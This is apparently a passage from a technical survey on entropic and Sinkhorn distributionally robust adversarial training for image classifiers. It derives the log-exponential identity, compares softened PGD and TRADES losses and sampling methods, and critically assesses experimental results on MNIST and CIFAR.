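The attacks described so far produce one perturbed version of each training image. Entropic methods instead use a perturbation distribution over many versions. They penalize the adversary for departing from a reference distribution, such as uniform noise in the $\varepsilon$-ball, and the entropic strength $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### The log-exponential identity

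Let $\nu$ be the reference distribution over perturbed versions $x'$ of one example, and let $f(x')$ be the loss at $x'$. The adversary picks the distribution $q$ that maximises the expected loss minus $\kappa$ times the divergence from $\nu$. This problem has a closed-form solution:

$$\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)\Big\}=\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{f/\kappa}\big],\qquad \frac{dq^*}{d\nu}(x')=\frac{e^{f(x')/\kappa}}{\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^{f/\kappa}]}.$$

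To prove it, write out $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$ and rearrange, which gives for every $q$

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)=\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{f/\kappa}\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last term is exactly how far an adversary using $q$ instead of $q^*$ falls short of the optimum. It is zero only when $q = q^*$, so the optimum is unique. If $\nu$ is uniform, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)$ is a constant minus the entropy of $q$, hence the name "entropic".

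Suppose an example has three equally likely perturbations, with losses of 0, 1 and 2:

| $\kappa$ | Weights on losses 0, 1, 2 | Expected loss | Value after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

As $\kappa$ grows, the weights approach the reference probabilities and the value approaches the mean loss, 1. As $\kappa$ falls to 0, the value approaches the maximum loss, 2. At $\kappa=0.1$ the adversary almost always picks the worst perturbation, but incurs a penalty of $0.1\log 3\approx 0.11$ for concentrating on one option in three. In general, if the perturbations with the maximum loss $M$ have total reference probability $p$, the value lies between $M-\kappa\log(1/p)$ and $M$.

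### The Sinkhorn robust objective

The Sinkhorn distance, which Cuturi proposed in 2013 as a faster substitute for the Wasserstein distance, adds an entropy term to the transport plan. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use it to define the adversary's budget. With labels fixed, their definition reads

$$W_{c,\kappa}(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x',x)]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes\nu)\Big\},$$

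where $P\otimes\nu$ draws $x$ from the data and $x'$ independently from $\nu$. The reference $\nu$ now covers the whole input space and is the same for every example. It may be a Gaussian or simply volume, in which case $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ stands for an integral. The robust objective is the largest expected loss over all $Q$ with $W_{c,\kappa}(P,Q)\le\rho$.

Despite its name, this quantity is not a distance. If $\nu$ is continuous, a finite training set is infinitely far from itself, because a point mass has infinite divergence from $\nu$. The Sinkhorn ball around the training data therefore excludes the training data. To describe what it contains, Wang, Gao and Xie reweight the reference around each example:

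$$\frac{dK_x}{d\nu}(x')=\frac{e^{-c(x',x)/\kappa}}{\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\nu}[e^{-c(u,x)/\kappa}]}.$$

If the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance and $\nu$ is volume, $K_x$ is Gaussian noise around $x$ with variance $\kappa$ in every coordinate. Writing $\pi_x$ for the distribution of $x'$ given $x$, they show that the budget constraint is equivalent to

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_x\,\|\,K_x)\big]\le\bar\rho,\qquad \bar\rho=\rho+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\nu}\big[e^{-c(u,x)/\kappa}\big]\Big].$$

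The adversary thus starts from noisy copies of the data and has a shared budget for tilting the noise towards higher losses. If $\bar\rho=0$, it cannot tilt the noise, and the method reduces to training on randomly perturbed images. If $\bar\rho<0$, no distribution is within the budget.

The dual problem is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\nu}\exp\Big(\frac{\ell_\theta(x',y)-\lambda c(x',x)}{\lambda\kappa}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

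As in the Wasserstein dual, each example has its own maximisation, here of the expected loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost and minus $\lambda\kappa$ times the divergence from $\nu$. The identity solves this with strength $\lambda\kappa$, which proves that the dual is an upper bound. Wang, Gao and Xie prove equality, in the main case of a positive optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, by constructing the worst-case distribution. It sends each $x$ to the density

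$$\frac{d\pi_x^*}{d\nu}(x')\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{\ell_\theta(x',y)-\lambda^*c(x',x)}{\lambda^*\kappa}\Big).$$

The theorem requires a measurable loss and a transport cost that is finite almost everywhere under $\nu$, but not concavity or continuity. As $\kappa$ tends to 0, the log-exponential becomes a maximum over the support of $\nu$. If that support is the whole input space, this limit is the Wasserstein dual of Blanchet and Murthy.

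In the two-point example, the losses rise by 3 and 1 per unit moved. Suppose the cost is $t^2/2$ and $\bar\rho=0.5$. With the same budget, the order-2 Wasserstein adversary moved the points by 1.34 and 0.45 and raised the mean loss by 2.24. The Sinkhorn adversary shifts them by the same amounts on average and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\kappa$. It also raises the mean loss by 2.24, because the noise averages out when the loss is linear. The entropy term therefore changes the worst-case value here only through $\bar\rho$, and it has a further effect only if the loss is nonlinear.

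### Why the worst case spreads out

With $n$ training examples, the Wasserstein objective has a worst-case distribution supported on at most $n+1$ points. Each example moves to one destination, except that one example may split between two to use up the budget. The Sinkhorn worst-case distribution instead has positive density wherever $\nu$ does.

The entropy term causes this. Suppose the adversary gives some region no probability. Moving a small share $s$ of the probability there lowers the expected gain by an amount proportional to $s$, but it also lowers the divergence penalty by about $\lambda\kappa\,s\log(1/s)$. For small enough $s$, the penalty falls by more than the expected gain does, so the best distribution gives every region some probability. This is also why the harmless perturbation in the three-loss example keeps a weight of 0.09 at $\kappa=1$.

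Wang, Gao and Xie see the spread as a possible advantage. Real data often follow a continuous distribution, so a worst case concentrated on a few points may guard against the wrong shifts. This argument is sensible for ordinary changes in the data, such as a new camera, but weaker for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can submit the single worst image.

### Smoothing the pointwise adversary

The Sinkhorn theorem does not cover the capped cost that recovers PGD training, because that cost is infinite outside the ball. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, therefore regularise the ball problem directly. They give each example its own reference, the uniform distribution $U_\varepsilon(x)$ on its ball, and solve

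$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{\pi:\;\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell_\theta(x',y)]-\kappa\,D_\phi(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big\},$$

where $\pi_0$ draws $x$ from the data and $x'$ from $U_\varepsilon(x)$. The family of divergences $D_\phi$ includes KL, for which the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U_\varepsilon(x)}\exp\big(\ell_\theta(x',y)/\kappa\big)\Big].$$

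The objective has no multiplier, so the examples do not share a budget. The adversary is pointwise, with a softened maximum. As $\kappa$ falls to 0, the objective tends to the PGD training loss, and as $\kappa$ grows, it tends to the average loss under uniform noise.

Other divergences give other weights. With a quadratic divergence, the adversary in the three-loss example at $\kappa=1$ uses weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, for a value of 1.33, so it can give harmless perturbations no weight. Wang, Gao and Xie also find the quadratic divergence more stable than KL at small $\kappa$, where $e^{f/\kappa}$ can exceed the range of floating-point numbers. But subtracting the largest sampled loss before taking exponentials avoids the overflow, and they use KL in their neural network experiments.

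When $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ are both small, the objective is approximately the clean loss plus a penalty on the input gradient $g=\nabla_x\ell_\theta(x,y)$. The form of the penalty depends on their ratio. Let $b$ be a random point in the unit ball:

| Ratio $\varepsilon/\kappa$ | Penalty added to the clean loss |
|---|---|
| Tends to infinity | $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_P\Vert g\Vert_*$ |
| Tends to a constant $C$ | $\dfrac{\varepsilon}{C}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log\mathbb{E}_b\,e^{C\langle g,b\rangle}\big]$ |
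| Tends to zero | $\dfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Var}_b\langle g,b\rangle\big]$ |

All three follow from replacing the loss by its linear approximation, which makes the penalty $\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_b\exp(\varepsilon\langle g,b\rangle/\kappa)$. If the ratio is large, the direction $b$ that maximizes $\langle g,b\rangle$ dominates the expectation, and the result is the gradient-norm penalty of an unsmoothed pointwise adversary. If the ratio is small, the penalty is roughly the variance of $\varepsilon\langle g,b\rangle$ divided by $2\kappa$, since the mean is zero by symmetry.

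Wang, Gao and Xie state the approximation error as $o(\varepsilon)$ in every case. The variance penalty is itself $o(\varepsilon)$, so their bound would hold even without it. Their proof supports a sharper result, in which the linear approximation has an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ and the penalty is of order $\varepsilon^2/\kappa$, which is much larger when $\kappa$ is small.

If the ball uses the largest pixel change, the variance is one third of the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient. The two-point example shows how this shifts the emphasis between examples. With a radius of 1, the softened losses rise by:

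| $\kappa$ | First point (slope 3) | Second point (slope 1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Without smoothing, the first rise is three times the second, but at $\kappa=10$ the ratio is about nine because the penalty has become quadratic in the slope. A large $\kappa$ therefore weakens the adversary on every example, but least on those with the steepest losses.

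### Softened PGD and TRADES losses

For PGD training, the exponential cancels the logarithm in the cross-entropy, and the softened loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U_\varepsilon(x)}\big([h_\theta(x')]_y\big)^{-1/\kappa}\Big].$$

This is the cross-entropy of an averaged probability of the true class, where $\kappa$ determines the kind of average. PGD training uses the lowest probability in the ball, $\kappa=1$ gives the harmonic mean, and the limit of large $\kappa$ gives the geometric mean. If the true class has probability 0.9 at half the perturbations and 0.1 at the other half, the loss is 2.30 for PGD training, 1.71 at $\kappa=1$ and 1.20 in the limit.

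The identity also covers TRADES, because it works on one example at a time and $f$ may therefore depend on $x$ as well as $x'$. The clean term comes out of the exponential:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)+\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U_\varepsilon(x)}\exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x')\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increases the penalty and also makes the adversary more selective, as dividing $\kappa$ by six would. The KL term's gradient is zero at the clean image, so its gradient penalties at the two extremes in the table of ratios are both zero. The term's leading effect is second-order, and for large $\kappa$ it is $\beta$ times the average change in prediction under uniform noise.

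Wang, Gao and Xie trained the softened PGD loss on small convolutional networks for MNIST and two similar data sets, with $\varepsilon=0.45$ and $\kappa=0.9$. They did not train the TRADES version, which follows from the identity. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* gives an approximate counterpart to both losses. Its method maximises the expected loss plus $\kappa$ times the entropy over distributions on the ball, which is the same inner problem up to a constant. But it restricts the adversary to simple families, such as a Gaussian squashed into the ball or the output of a generator network. By the identity, its value is therefore below the log-exponential by $\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. Its experiments used cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house-number images, and the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10.

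The Sinkhorn objective has been tested less on whole networks. In their 2021 experiments, Wang, Gao and Xie trained only a linear classifier on features from a fixed ResNet-18, and they tuned $\lambda$ by hand instead of setting a budget. Yang, Zhou and Lu trained neural networks with a fixed penalty in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025). They replaced the logarithm with a minimisation over one extra number per example, which is easier to estimate from samples.

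Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, arrived at nearly the same method without using transport. Their perturbation density is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\ell_\theta(x',y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|^2\Big),$$

which is the Sinkhorn worst case for a squared-distance cost with $\lambda=\gamma$ and $\kappa=1/\gamma$. But they minimise the mean loss under this density, not the log-exponential value. In the three-loss example at $\kappa=1$, that would be 1.58 instead of 1.31. The gradients differ too:

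$$\nabla_\theta\,\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{f/\kappa}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\nabla_\theta f],\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[f]=\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\nabla_\theta f]+\frac1\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}_{q^*}(f,\nabla_\theta f).$$

The covariance appears because changing the weights also changes the density. Adversarial training usually draws samples and then treats them as fixed. Such an update omits the covariance and therefore follows the gradient of the log-exponential objective. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) also states the problem as minimising the mean loss under the worst-case distribution, but gives the gradient without the covariance. That gradient is correct for the penalised Sinkhorn problem, but not for the mean loss as written.

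### The case for smoothing

The maximum loss over perturbations has a kink wherever two perturbations tie for the maximum. If one perturbation has loss $\theta$ and another $-\theta$, the worst case is $|\theta|$, and its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. With equal reference weights, the softened version is $\kappa\log\cosh(\theta/\kappa)$, whose gradient $\tanh(\theta/\kappa)$ changes smoothly. Near the tie, each optimiser step then uses both perturbations instead of switching between them.

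Smoothing also allows stronger convergence guarantees. Wang shows that the entropic version does not need the concavity that Sinha and colleagues require, provided the perturbation density satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that a random walk converges to that density. This condition is milder than concavity, but a density with well-separated peaks may satisfy it only with a tiny constant, which makes sampling very slow.

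The softened objective depends on the loss throughout the ball, not only along one gradient path. Wang, Gao and Xie illustrate this with a one-dimensional loss that has many local maxima on the interval from −5 to 5. A linear approximation at 0 gives the wrong maximum, while the entropic density at small $\kappa$ concentrates near the true maximum at 5. They computed that density on a grid of 10,000 points, which is impossible for images.

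*Adversarial Distributional Training* provides evidence from image experiments for relying less on a single attack. A CIFAR-10 model trained on one-step FGSM attacks was 79.86% accurate against FGSM but 0.12% against 20-step PGD. Another defence, feature scattering, gave 70.85% accuracy against PGD but 37.45% against an attack on the network's internal features. Perturbations from the learned distributions also varied more than those from PGD with random restarts, with mean distances between perturbations of 1.95 and 1.56 respectively.

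These failures are a good reason to avoid weak or unusual training attacks, but PGD training did not fail this way. Its accuracy was 50.03% under PGD and 50.46% under the feature attack. *Adversarial Distributional Training* gives a better argument for the entropy term by varying the term's strength across 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Robustness generally improved with more entropy, then declined when there was too much.

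### How much weaker the adversary becomes

For the same ball, the softened loss never exceeds the true worst-case loss, so it can be low even when a rare perturbation fools the model. The gap can reach $\kappa\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference probability of the damaging region, and $p$ is tiny in high dimensions.

A linear loss shows the scale of the problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose the gradient has the same size at each of them and the worst perturbation in the ball raises the loss by 2. The softened loss then rises by:

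| $\kappa$ | Reference uniform over the ball | Reference uniform over its corners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| 0.0001 | 1.21 | 1.79 |

Setting $\kappa=1$ worked well with three perturbations, but here it almost eliminates the attack. Each pixel contributes only a tiny share of the increase in loss, so the gain from moving it consistently in the harmful direction is smaller than the entropy penalty. A smaller $\kappa$ restores the attack but also brings back the sharp maximum that smoothing was meant to avoid.

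By the same calculation, the MNIST setting of $\kappa=0.9$ with 784 pixels gives a rise of about 0.001, or 0.003 if the ball is Euclidean. Wang, Gao and Xie's model still made fewer errors than models trained on one-step and iterated gradient attacks. The loss is not linear over a ball that large, so its curvature may explain the benefit. But training in this setting is closer to training on random noise than to training on a slightly softened PGD attack.

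The learned distributions in *Adversarial Distributional Training* seem to contradict this calculation. With a nominal strength of 0.01, they should be close to uniform noise, yet the explicit Gaussian attack reduced the PGD-trained model's accuracy to 49.97%, as low as PGD did. The optimisation may have stopped well before the entropy term took full effect, or the code may average the entropy over pixels where the paper's formula sums it, which would divide the effective $\kappa$ by 3,072. Values of $\kappa$ from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

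The value also depends on the reference distribution. If the three perturbations with losses 0, 1 and 2 had reference probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the value at $\kappa=1$ would fall from 1.31 to 0.46. A uniform reference on the ball gives little weight to where strong attacks end up. In Bui and colleagues' measurements, PGD moved about 80% of pixels by more than nine tenths of the radius, whereas uniform noise moves 10% of them that far. A reference on the corners gives a stronger adversary at every $\kappa$ in the table, but it excludes all perturbations inside the ball.

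In the Sinkhorn version, the reference and the cost together determine the noise around each image, and $\kappa$ controls both the variance of that noise and the softness of the maximum. If the cost is half the squared distance, a noise standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel requires $\kappa\approx0.001$. The softness in units of loss is then $0.001\lambda$, so it cannot be set separately from the transport penalty.

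## Sampling from the perturbation distribution

Training on an entropic objective requires averaging over the perturbation distribution. Its density has a simple formula, but only up to a normalising constant, which is an integral over all possible perturbations. On CIFAR-10, even a grid with two values per colour channel of each pixel would have $2^{3072}$ points. Every practical method therefore uses a few samples per image, and the methods differ mainly in whether they use gradients to move those samples towards high losses.

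### Why random samples miss the attack

Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 1 in each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The worst point in the ball moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ and raises the loss by $3072\,\varepsilon$. At a uniformly random point, each pixel's displacement has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2/3$, so the change in loss has a standard deviation of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{3072/3}=32\,\varepsilon .$$

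A typical random sample thus changes the loss by about 1% as much as the attack does, and half of all samples lower it.

Drawing more samples hardly helps. The best of a million raises the loss by about $155\,\varepsilon$, or 5% of the maximum, and the chance that a random point reaches even half the maximum is below $10^{-500}$. A single gradient gives the harmful direction for every pixel, and for this loss one FGSM step lands exactly on the worst point. The gap is smaller if only a few pixels matter. With 12 relevant pixels, the maximum increase is $12\,\varepsilon$ and a random perturbation typically changes the loss by about $2\,\varepsilon$.

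The same problem affects estimates of the softened loss. For a linear loss like this one, random sampling works only when the adversary raises the loss very little. If the worst perturbation raises the loss by 2, the softened loss at $\kappa=0.0001$ should rise by 1.21. An estimate from random samples cannot exceed the largest sampled loss, which is about 0.10 for a million samples. At $\kappa=0.01$, a few thousand samples give a good estimate, but the true rise is only 0.022.

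### The logarithm of a sample average

The Sinkhorn dual has a further difficulty. With $m$ noisy copies $x'_j$ of an example, drawn from the noise distribution $K_x$, the natural estimate of its term in the dual is

$$\lambda\kappa\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e^{\ell_\theta(x'_j,y)/(\lambda\kappa)}\Big).$$

The sample average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the estimate is too low on average. In the earlier example with losses of 0, 1 and 2 and a strength of 1, the true value is 1.31. The estimate averages 1.00 with one sample and 1.15 with two. With $m$ samples, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$. The gradient has a similar bias.

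Wang and colleagues (2021) reduce this bias for the Sinkhorn objective with multilevel Monte Carlo. They pick a level $l$ at random, up to a maximum $L$, with probability proportional to $2^{-l}$, and draw $2^l$ samples. They then compute the estimate above from all the samples and subtract the average of the estimates from the two halves. This difference measures how much doubling the sample size changes the estimate. They divide it by the probability of picking $l$, so that on average the result equals the estimate from $2^L$ samples. For $L=10$, the direct estimate needs 1,024 samples, while the randomised one needs 5.5 on average.

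Their proof that this procedure is close to optimal assumes a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which holds for the linear classifier they trained but not for a neural network. The correction also draws its samples from the same distribution as before, so if 1,024 noisy copies would all miss the attack, the corrected estimate, which needs less computation, would miss it too.

### Nested stochastic gradients

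Yang and colleagues avoid the logarithm by introducing one extra number $\eta$ for each example:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\lambda\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\nu}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_\theta(x',y)-\lambda c(x',x)-\eta}{\lambda\kappa}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The function $f^*$ depends on the divergence. For KL it is $e^t-1$, and the minimum is then exactly the log-exponential value. The inputs are $\lambda$, $\kappa$, the divergence, the reference noise $\nu$ and the batch sizes. Each training step has two parts:

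1. Draw noisy copies of an example, compute their losses and take several gradient steps on $\eta$.
2. Update the network with the average of $w_j\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(x'_j,y)$, where the weight $w_j$ is the derivative of $f^*$ at copy $j$.

The steps on $\eta$ need only loss values, so each noisy copy used in the update requires one gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The method takes no gradients with respect to the image. It can give more weight to the most harmful noise it draws, but it can't search for more harmful noise.

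An imperfect $\eta$ causes an error in the network's gradient. Yang and colleagues bound this error by a constant times the remaining inner gradient. But fitting $\eta$ exactly to a small set of samples brings back the logarithm of a sample average and its bias, so their guarantee depends on large inner batches.

With only one sample, the method is no longer adversarial. The best $\eta$ makes the average weight equal to 1, so a single sample gets a weight of 1, and the update is ordinary training on a noisy image. Yang and colleagues used one Gaussian sample per training example in both of their classification experiments. They ran eight inner steps, so $\eta$ may not have reached its optimum, but any remaining effect would come from weighting some examples more than others.

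The CIFAR-10 model was a logistic regression on 250 features per image, extracted with a fixed ResNet-50. The MNIST model was LeNet, a small convolutional network. The table lists the percentage accuracies of the Sinkhorn method, plain training, and a method that reweights the data using an $f$-divergence but does not perturb them.

| Model | Attack | Radius | Plain | $f$-divergence | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
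| Logistic regression | None | 0 | 70.8 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
| Logistic regression | PGD | 0.05 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 75.2 |
| Logistic regression | PGD | 0.35 | 9.5 | 27.0 | 58.8 |
| LeNet | None | 0 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 97.3 |
| LeNet | PGD | 0.05 | 57.5 | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| LeNet | PGD | 0.35 | 54.6 | 79.5 | 83.5 |

The differences are large, but the attacks are weak. Yang and colleagues generated them on the model at initialisation so that every method would be evaluated on the same 1,000 test examples. An untrained network's gradients are a poor guide to the trained network's weaknesses. This would explain why a sevenfold increase in radius lowers the plain LeNet's score by only three points, and why the Sinkhorn LeNet scores 85.39% under a Euclidean PGD attack at all three radii tested.

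The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same Gaussian noise with equal weights, so the gains could come from the noise alone. The results show some robustness to fixed distortions, but not whether the trained models resist an attacker who can use their gradients.

### Langevin sampling

Wang, in the 2025 paper on iterative sampling, uses image gradients to draw from the worst-case distribution itself. For a cost of half the squared Euclidean distance, the update is

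$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\tau\Big(\frac1\lambda\nabla_x\ell_\theta(x^t,y)-(x^t-x)\Big)+\sqrt{2\tau\kappa}\;\xi^t,$$

where $\tau$ is the step size and $\xi^t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The loss gradient pushes the image towards higher losses, the transport cost pulls it back towards the original, and the noise keeps it from settling at a single point. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. With small steps and enough of them, the distribution of $x^t$ approaches the Sinkhorn worst case, whose normalising constant drops out because the update uses only the gradient of the log-density.

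In the basic version, each training step runs a new chain of $T$ updates, which requires $T$ image gradients and one parameter gradient. Stopping the chain early and using a finite step size both introduce errors. The convergence theorem relies on a log-Sobolev constant, and for a loss with range $B$ the proven value of that constant shrinks like $e^{-4B/(\lambda\kappa)}$. Wang illustrates the method with $\lambda=20$ and $\kappa=0.1$. With these values and a loss that ranges over 5 units, the theorem requires more than a billion steps per sample. This is a worst-case bound, and real chains may converge much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that ten or twenty steps are enough.

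A version that needs less computation per batch stores a perturbed copy of every training image and advances it by one step whenever the image appears in a batch. This takes one image gradient per visit, but the network keeps changing while the chain runs, so the distribution each chain is meant to sample from changes too. Wang proves convergence for an idealised version with infinitely many samples per image. The bound on total computation is no better than for the basic version, and it also grows with the ratio of the training set size to the batch size.

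The experiments used the version that takes less compute to train small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then tested them against projected gradient attacks with bounded Euclidean norm. The baseline was Wasserstein training with a fixed penalty. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn models made fewer errors at every attack size, with $\kappa=0.1$ best against small attacks and $\kappa=1$ best against large ones. On CIFAR-10, $\kappa=0.01$ improved on the baseline, but at $\kappa=1$ clean accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. This drop is unsurprising if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because $\kappa=1$ means noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel.

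Wang reports tuning the methods so that perturbations stay within 4% of the average image norm, which is hard to reconcile with the noise level. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, 4% is at most 2.2, but the noise alone has a norm of about 5.5 at $\kappa=0.01$. The results appear only as curves, with no comparison to TRADES or PGD-AT and no AutoAttack evaluation. They suggest that sampling improves on a fixed-penalty method, which was a weak baseline in Bui and colleagues' experiments. Jagatap and colleagues, who sample from nearly the same density, report robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that is competitive with or better than that of several earlier defences.

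### Interacting particles

*Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* introduces a method called GLOT-DR that moves several perturbed copies of each image together. Its transport problem starts with $n+1$ copies of every training image. An infinite cost keeps one copy fixed, as in Bui and colleagues' triple, while the other $n$ can move anywhere in the $\varepsilon$-ball. The transport distance has order infinity, so the images do not share a budget. Adding entropy gives each moving copy the density

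$$q(x'\mid x,y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac1\kappa\big[\alpha\,s(x,x')+\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x'),y)\big]\Big)\quad\text{on } B_\varepsilon(x).$$

Here $s$ is the average of the KL divergences in both directions between the clean and perturbed predictions, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The entropic problem therefore produces a TRADES-like penalty combined with the PGD-AT loss. The network then trains on the average of these terms over the copies.

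For adversarial training, the method adds a "global" term that pulls the internal features of perturbed images towards those of clean images in the same class. The theorem behind the density assumes this term depends only on the clean images. Here it also depends on the perturbed images, so the formula above is no longer the exact solution.

The method samples with Stein variational gradient descent. For copies $x_1,\dots,x_n$, often called particles, each step is

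$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big[x_i+\frac{\alpha_t}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\Big(k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla_{x_j}\log q(x_j\mid x,y)+\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $k(x_j,x_i)=\exp(-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ is close to 1 for nearby particles and close to 0 for distant ones. Each particle follows a weighted average of its neighbours' gradients, while the derivative of $k$ pushes particles apart. A sampling run of $T$ steps takes $nT$ image gradients. The main source of error is the attempt to represent a distribution over 3,072 dimensions with a handful of points.

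The appendix gives an entropy setting equivalent to $\kappa=10$. At this setting, the density is close to uniform over the ball unless $\alpha$ is large, so an accurate sampler would return little more than random noise.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255, the results on the full test set were:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.36 | 52.21 | 49.00 |
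| TRADES | 81.64 | 53.11 | 49.77 |
| GLOT-DR | 84.13 | 53.18 | 49.94 |

This is a proper test of pointwise robustness, and it shows almost no gain over TRADES. The AutoAttack difference is 17 images out of 10,000. The same paper lists a previously published TRADES result of 49.06% and its own of 49.77%, so two runs of the same method differ by four times as much. The 2.5-point gain in clean accuracy over TRADES is more substantial.

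The paper doesn't give the number of particles for this experiment or test GLOT-DR without its global term, so the source of the gain is unclear. In an experiment on learning from partly labelled data, clean accuracy rose from 88.1% with one particle to 89.4% with eight, which supports using several particles, but for a different task.

### Learned distributions

*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* presents adversarial distributional training (ADT), which fits a simple distribution over perturbations instead of sampling them from a prescribed density. ADT has an entropy term but no Wasserstein budget. The paper distinguishes it from distributionally robust optimisation because it models perturbations of each input, not changes in the data distribution.

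The main version perturbs an image by

$$\varepsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma\odot r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The hyperbolic tangent keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, so the method needs no projection. Each image has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which start afresh in each training step. The method draws $r$, computes the loss at the perturbed image and backpropagates through the formula to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, adding the gradient of the entropy.

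Seven steps with five samples each take 35 image gradients per example, five times as many as seven-step PGD. The samples give an unbiased gradient of the expected loss, so this method avoids the bias caused by the logarithm. Its errors come from stopping after seven steps and from using a family of distributions that treats the pixels as independent given $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

Two faster versions train a generator network to produce the distribution from the image, and draw one sample per step. In the first, the generator outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$. In the second, it turns random noise directly into perturbations, which allows more complicated distributions but makes the entropy impossible to compute exactly.

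The table gives percentage accuracies for the main version. "Worst case" counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a white-box suite that includes PGD, a C&W-style attack and an attack on internal features. The radius was 4/255 for SVHN, 0.031 for the TRADES comparison and 8/255 elsewhere.

| Data | Base method | Measure | Base | ADT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
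| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | Worst case | 48.26 | 50.56 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | Worst case | 24.49 | 27.13 | 2.64 |
| SVHN | PGD-AT | Worst case | 73.38 | 75.55 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, $\beta=6$ | Worst case | 52.64 | 54.21 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT, early stopping | PGD, 100 steps | 54.20 | 55.01 | 0.81 |

These are the strongest results for any of the samplers, because the gains hold across three data sets and two base losses, and the attacks target the trained models. Extra computation probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since the generator version that outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ uses one sample per step and still gains 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. But early stopping reduces the gain. Under the same 100-step attack, the gain was 2.29 points without early stopping and 0.81 with it, although the network also differed. For the generator versions, the gain with early stopping was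 0.2 to 0.4 points. The paper doesn't report the spread over seeds.

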